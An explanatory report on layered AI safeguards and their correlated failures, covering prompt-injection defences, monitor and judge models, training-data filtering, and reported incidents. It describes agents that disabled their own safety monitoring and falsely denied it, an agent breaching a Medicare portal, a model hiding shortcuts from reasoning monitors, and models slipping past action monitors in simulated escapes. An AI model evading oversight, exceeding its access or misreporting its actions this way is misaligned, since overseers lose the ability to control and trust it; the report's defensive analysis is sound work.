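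Whether CaMeL is worth its cost depends on the model and on the firm's other safeguards. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month, one of them contains a hostile instruction, and a spending limit caps the loss at $5,000. The expected monthly loss is about $1,800 at the rate at which attacks succeed against GPT-4.1, and $75 at the rate for Fable 5. If CaMeL makes a strong model fail at 13 more tasks in every 100, and a person paid $40 an hour spends five minutes on each, the extra failures cost about $430 a month. Weaker models lost about 27 points in the test, so their extra failures would cost about $900. CaMeL would be worthwhile with GPT-4.1 but not with Fable 5. Without the spending limit, an attack might cost $50,000, and CaMeL would be worthwhile with both models.

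### Doctors who gradually step back

Other deployments rely on people to check the model's decisions. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

| Stage | Review | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
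| First 100 patients | A physician approves every prescription | Stops an error before it reaches the patient |
| Up to the 500th patient | A physician reviews every decision afterwards | Shortens the time a patient uses the wrong treatment |
| Later patients | A physician checks a weekly sample | Reveals frequent errors |

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. This limit remains when the review becomes less strict, and it probably does more to prevent serious harm than the review does, because the model cannot prescribe an opioid even if it makes a serious error. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months from the launch. It exempts the company from certain rules but states that the exemption is not an endorsement of the company's AI.

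If 100 patients receive no wrong prescriptions, the formula for driverless cars gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. With 500 patients, it gives the same confidence that the rate is below 0.6%. As with the cars, this holds only while the software and the mix of patients stay the same.

A weekly sample detects large changes well but often misses small ones. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1% are wrong, the physician has an 18% chance of seeing an error in a given week. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, the chance rises to 64%. That may be adequate for acne creams but would not be for heart medicines. Nolla could make the schedule safer with little extra work by returning to full review for a while after each major update.

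### Wrong answers about voting

A safeguard outside the model works only where someone has installed it. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots, conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of their answers to practical questions about voting were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story adds that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

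Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results when testing on the web. If so, inactive safeguards do not explain most of Claude's errors. If Anthropic was right, people who use Claude through another company's app might lack the same protection unless that company adds its own.

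Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that it makes sense to study models when it comes to election questions, because the harm comes from people relying on false answers. The large differences between chatbots support this, though some of the differences may come from how each product searches the web. A company that cannot quickly correct its model can have the chatbot respond to questions about deadlines with a link to the state's election office. This prevents the chatbot from giving a wrong date whenever the software recognises the question.

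### When anyone can download the model

All of these measures need someone to operate them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run a copy with no spending limits or reviewers, or retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Waymo can restrict its whole fleet within a day, but a developer cannot recall downloaded weights. Any protection meant to come with every copy must therefore be in the model.

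One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). A program searched each document for suspicious terms, and the more than 90% of documents that contained fewer than two passed. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the others. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of them and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

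The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but much worse on the dangerous topics. They did no better than chance on questions without multiple-choice options to compare. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by retraining them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models still substantially resisted this retraining, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo earlier safeguards.

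Filtering makes an attack harder but not impossible. The retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which many people can afford to rent. Finding suitable text may be harder, since the collection and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to produce. The filtered models also answered well when given a relevant document, which an attacker could supply. Adding another method, which disrupts the model's internal processing of such text, prevented this. But combining retraining with supplied documents defeated every defence in the study.

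Filtering training data also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. When other researchers removed rude and hateful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing such text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up a bad tendency from almost any part of the data.

Potential targets can still change their own surroundings. An email scanner checks a dangerous link the same way whichever model wrote the message, and a company that fixes a flaw in its software closes it to attackers using any model. However, the potential victims have to do this work, and the developer who released the model does not have to pay for it.

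## Do layers of AI safeguards fail together?

A company that keeps its model's weights private can combine many protections, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, limiting the model's permissions and having a second model monitor it. None of these is reliable enough alone to rule out a catastrophe, so Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe defence in depth as part of their approach.

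Extra layers of safeguards help less when they tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add no protection.

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all ten, as in the beta-factor model for redundant sensors. The probability that all ten fail is then

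*0.09¹⁰ + 0.01 ≈ 0.01*

Together, the ten safeguards are no better than a single safeguard that fails one time in 100. Three of them would do almost as well as all ten.

### Seven techniques and their weak points

Alignment techniques are ways of training or designing an AI to behave as people intend. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study of which AI safety techniques fail under the same conditions, so they judged whether each of seven alignment techniques might fail under each of seven conditions.

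Two of the conditions concern AI development. Developers may be unwilling to accept lower performance for safety, and AI may become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. Three concern misbehaviour. Models may learn early in training to feign good behaviour, AI systems may collude, and training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave much more widely. The last two concern the training itself. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing one, and good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

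| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's judgements | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
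| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A new kind of system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

Human feedback, for example, depends on people recognising a good answer, so it may fail once a model's work is too advanced for them to judge. It isn't exposed to collusion between AIs, because it involves only one.

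Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but all three may fail under the same five conditions, so combining them adds less protection than it seems to. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these conditions but would probably make models less capable. Debate and representation engineering complement each other, since the only condition in the table that may defeat both is behaviour that does not carry over safely. However, as far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has yet built debate into a highly capable general model.

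They recommend that researchers often favour a technique that fails in different cases from existing ones over a more reliable one that fails in the same cases. Suppose a company's current safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance.

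The table contains judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. It records whether a technique might fail under a condition but not how likely that is, so a remote possibility counts as much as a near certainty. The table is also inconsistent with the text in places. For example, the text says that AIs trained by iterated amplification may deceive or collude, but the table indicates that the technique would not fail under either condition. The comparison leaves out monitoring and other controls around the model, which may have quite different weaknesses.

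Two techniques can also be more alike than their descriptions suggest. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) mentions unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The developers of unlearning proposed it as a complement to training a model to refuse requests, but other researchers later found that the two work in similar ways.

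### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Shared mistakes among AI models are easier to measure because researchers can give many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

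Some of this overlap is unsurprising. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also pick the same ones more often than by chance. But the overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

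These overlaps greatly reduce the value of a panel. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The test had 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

*effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)*

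Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Human annotators are not fully independent either, but Kohli's corresponding figures for them were 4.0 to 5.8 votes on three sets of questions.

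*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those 17. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2.3% of problems, so a company that tests its safeguards two at a time may underestimate how often they all fail together. The true share could be lower than 5.2%, because 17 cases are few and a mistake in the answer key would look like a shared failure.

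AI models also make correlated errors outside exams. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents and found that programs written by separate agents also shared failures.

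### Choosing an AI to check another AI

Companies often use one model to judge another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's own, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores are partly deserved, because accurate models resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

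For example, one large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. A company that used the judge to choose between the two would have picked the less accurate model.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar preference in medicine. Eight models ranked unattributed answers to medical questions. Judges placed answers from their own model family 1.27 ranks closer to first than judges from other families did. Some judges were ranking their own answers, so the result does not show how much of the preference was for those answers and how much was for answers from other models in the same family.

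The obvious remedy is to choose a checker from another developer, but this may help less than choosing a more accurate one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities *p₁* and *p₂*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

*probability that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

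Across 15 models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

This follows from the formula. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate to 10% lowers the shared rate to 4.2%. Even if the correlation then rose to 0.5, the shared rate would be 5.5%. An AI checker's accuracy can therefore matter more than where it comes from.

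Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, one can ask each model whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and two models that both do this share an error. The method cannot catch models that consistently get the comparison backwards.

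### When AI writes, reviews and tests the same code

Programmers increasingly ask an AI model to write code and then to write tests for it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) examined what happens when the code is wrong. They collected faulty programs written by five models and had each model write tests both in the conversation where it had produced the faulty program and in a new conversation containing only the task description.

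Tests detected about 14% of the faults when they were written after the faulty code, compared with 25% when they were written from the description alone. Asking a model that could see the code to reason step by step or to verify its tests did not close the gap. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models saw faulty code, only about 3% of their tests exposed the fault, while many confirmed the wrong behaviour. Double-checking by nurses has the same problem, because the second person already knows the first one's answer.

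Starting a new conversation takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing, but the tests written that way still missed three-quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues had deliberately removed the easiest faults, so testers would probably do better on ordinary code.

Starting a new conversation also helps when a model reviews its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated their own code and actions more favourably in the conversation where they had produced them than in a new one. A model rated a working piece of code above a faulty one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it rated the code in the same response that contained it. Merely telling a model that it had written the code did not cause the bias.

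Separate reviewers also miss many errors. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude models 90 code changes written by AI agents. All had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. At all three effort settings, each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. The stricter standard may be unfair, since the requests for 32 of the 55 may not have required what the failing tests checked. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose software relies on such reviews.

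The reviews were still useful for their price. At the highest of these settings, the strongest model cost about 12 cents per review and wrongly rejected only two of the 35 correct changes. If one incoming change in six is wrong, its reviews would raise the share of correct changes from 83% to 91%. Models can also sometimes recognise their own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models that reviewed 89 insecure programs they had written recognised 70 as insecure. The test included no secure programs, so it did not measure false alarms.

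Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring how independent a checker is from the model that wrote the code:

*ratio = share of the writer's own flaws that the checker misses ÷ share of separately planted flaws that it misses*

If a checker misses 20% of planted flaws but 60% of the writer's own, three times as many of the writer's flaws get through as would if the checker and writer failed independently. A company could run this test before relying on an AI reviewer. The planted flaws need to be about as hard to find as the writer's, or the ratio of the two miss rates will mostly reflect the difference in difficulty.

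Ghanem thinks conventional analysis programs and mathematical proofs can provide the independence, so it does not have to come from a person. These tools do not learn from the same text as the model, so they can catch the kinds of flaw they cover even when the model misses them. People still have to decide what the software should do. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether models from one family fail together when they write, defend and attack the same software.

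### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Safeguards can also fail together because one weakens another. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and companies monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that went wrong. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

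The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which could easily have been mistaken for success. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so even a monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would have missed a larger share than before.

Similarly, when an employer punishes workers for reporting their own mistakes, they report fewer mistakes but may still make just as many. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The company gives up a training signal that might have reduced some bad behaviour, but the reasoning stays more useful as a warning.

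Dung and Mai raise a similar concern about representation engineering. If developers train a model until a detector no longer finds deception inside it, the model may have become more honest or merely harder to read. A company can reduce this risk by keeping at least one detector out of training and using it only to test the model.

### Safeguards within the agent's reach

An AI agent that can run commands and change files may be able to alter the software that is supposed to restrain it. By contrast, a power press cannot remove its own guard and a train cannot rewrite its signalling software, although workers sometimes override the safeguards on their machines.

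This has already happened outside experiments. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

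Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The cases do not show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI can publish only what it notices, and an agent that disables monitoring is harder to notice.

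Persistence alone can defeat a safeguard that looks strong. Suppose that a barrier stops 99% of attempts to get past it. An agent that tries once gets through 1% of the time. One that makes 200 attempts, each with the same chance, gets through with probability

*1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87*

If the system instead shuts the agent down after three blocked attempts, the probability is about 3%. The barrier is therefore much more effective if it also raises an alarm that the agent cannot switch off.

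Monitoring may become less dependable as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often slipped past a monitor that saw only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, these results measure their ability to escape undetected, not their inclination to try.

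Greater capability therefore weakens both the monitor that reads a model's reasoning and the monitor that watches its actions. A company that uses both has some protection if either one has an ordinary fault, but less against a much more capable model. The Institute concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### More varied layers or a better-behaved model?

This evidence is a reason for companies to build outer layers that differ more from the model and from one another. A second AI monitor probably shares many of the first one's blind spots, while a program that enforces permissions does not share the model's training.

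| Safeguard | A typical way it fails | What may fail with it |
|---|---|---|
| Second AI model | It accepts the same false claim | Other AI checkers |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The model does not write down what matters | Any safeguard that uses the same text |
| Permissions enforced by software | The software has a flaw, or a permitted action does harm | Every agent that runs on the same software |
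| Human approval | The person approves from habit | Other reviewers who see the same AI summary |
| Training the model to behave well | The good behaviour does not carry over to a new situation | Every copy of the model |

Layering different kinds of safeguards works best where people can specify the forbidden action, such as paying an unknown account. The layers protect less well when a permitted action causes the harm, such as giving subtly wrong advice. They also need upkeep, and each one adds software that can fail.

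The other conclusion is that companies should put more effort into the model's own dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it has the opportunity. A simple formula shows why:

*rate of harm = rate of harmful attempts × share of attempts that get past the safeguards*

If an agent attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000 and the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, harm occurs once in a million tasks. Halving either the rate of attempts or the share that get past the safeguards halves the harm. But if persistence lets 87% of attempts succeed, harm occurs about once in 11,500 tasks, and almost all the protection comes from how rarely the agent tries.

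However, good dispositions are hard to verify. By the formula for driverless cars, showing with 95% confidence that a model makes fewer than one harmful attempt per 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 test tasks with no harmful attempts. The test also has to resemble real use, and the testers need good monitoring to notice every attempt, so confidence in the model's dispositions depends partly on the outer layers.

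The two conclusions are compatible in principle, but acting on one leaves less money and information for the other. Any sign of misbehaviour that developers use to train a model becomes less reliable for checking it, as Google's case shows. The evidence so far favours varied layers for actions that people can define in advance, since those layers do not depend on guesses about what a model has learned. For harm that nobody can define in advance, companies have to rely more on the model's dispositions, even though the cheap ways to train those dispositions share many weaknesses.

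Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will develop the techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses, because a company that accepts lower performance risks falling behind its competitors. They suggest that publicly funded projects could develop these techniques instead.
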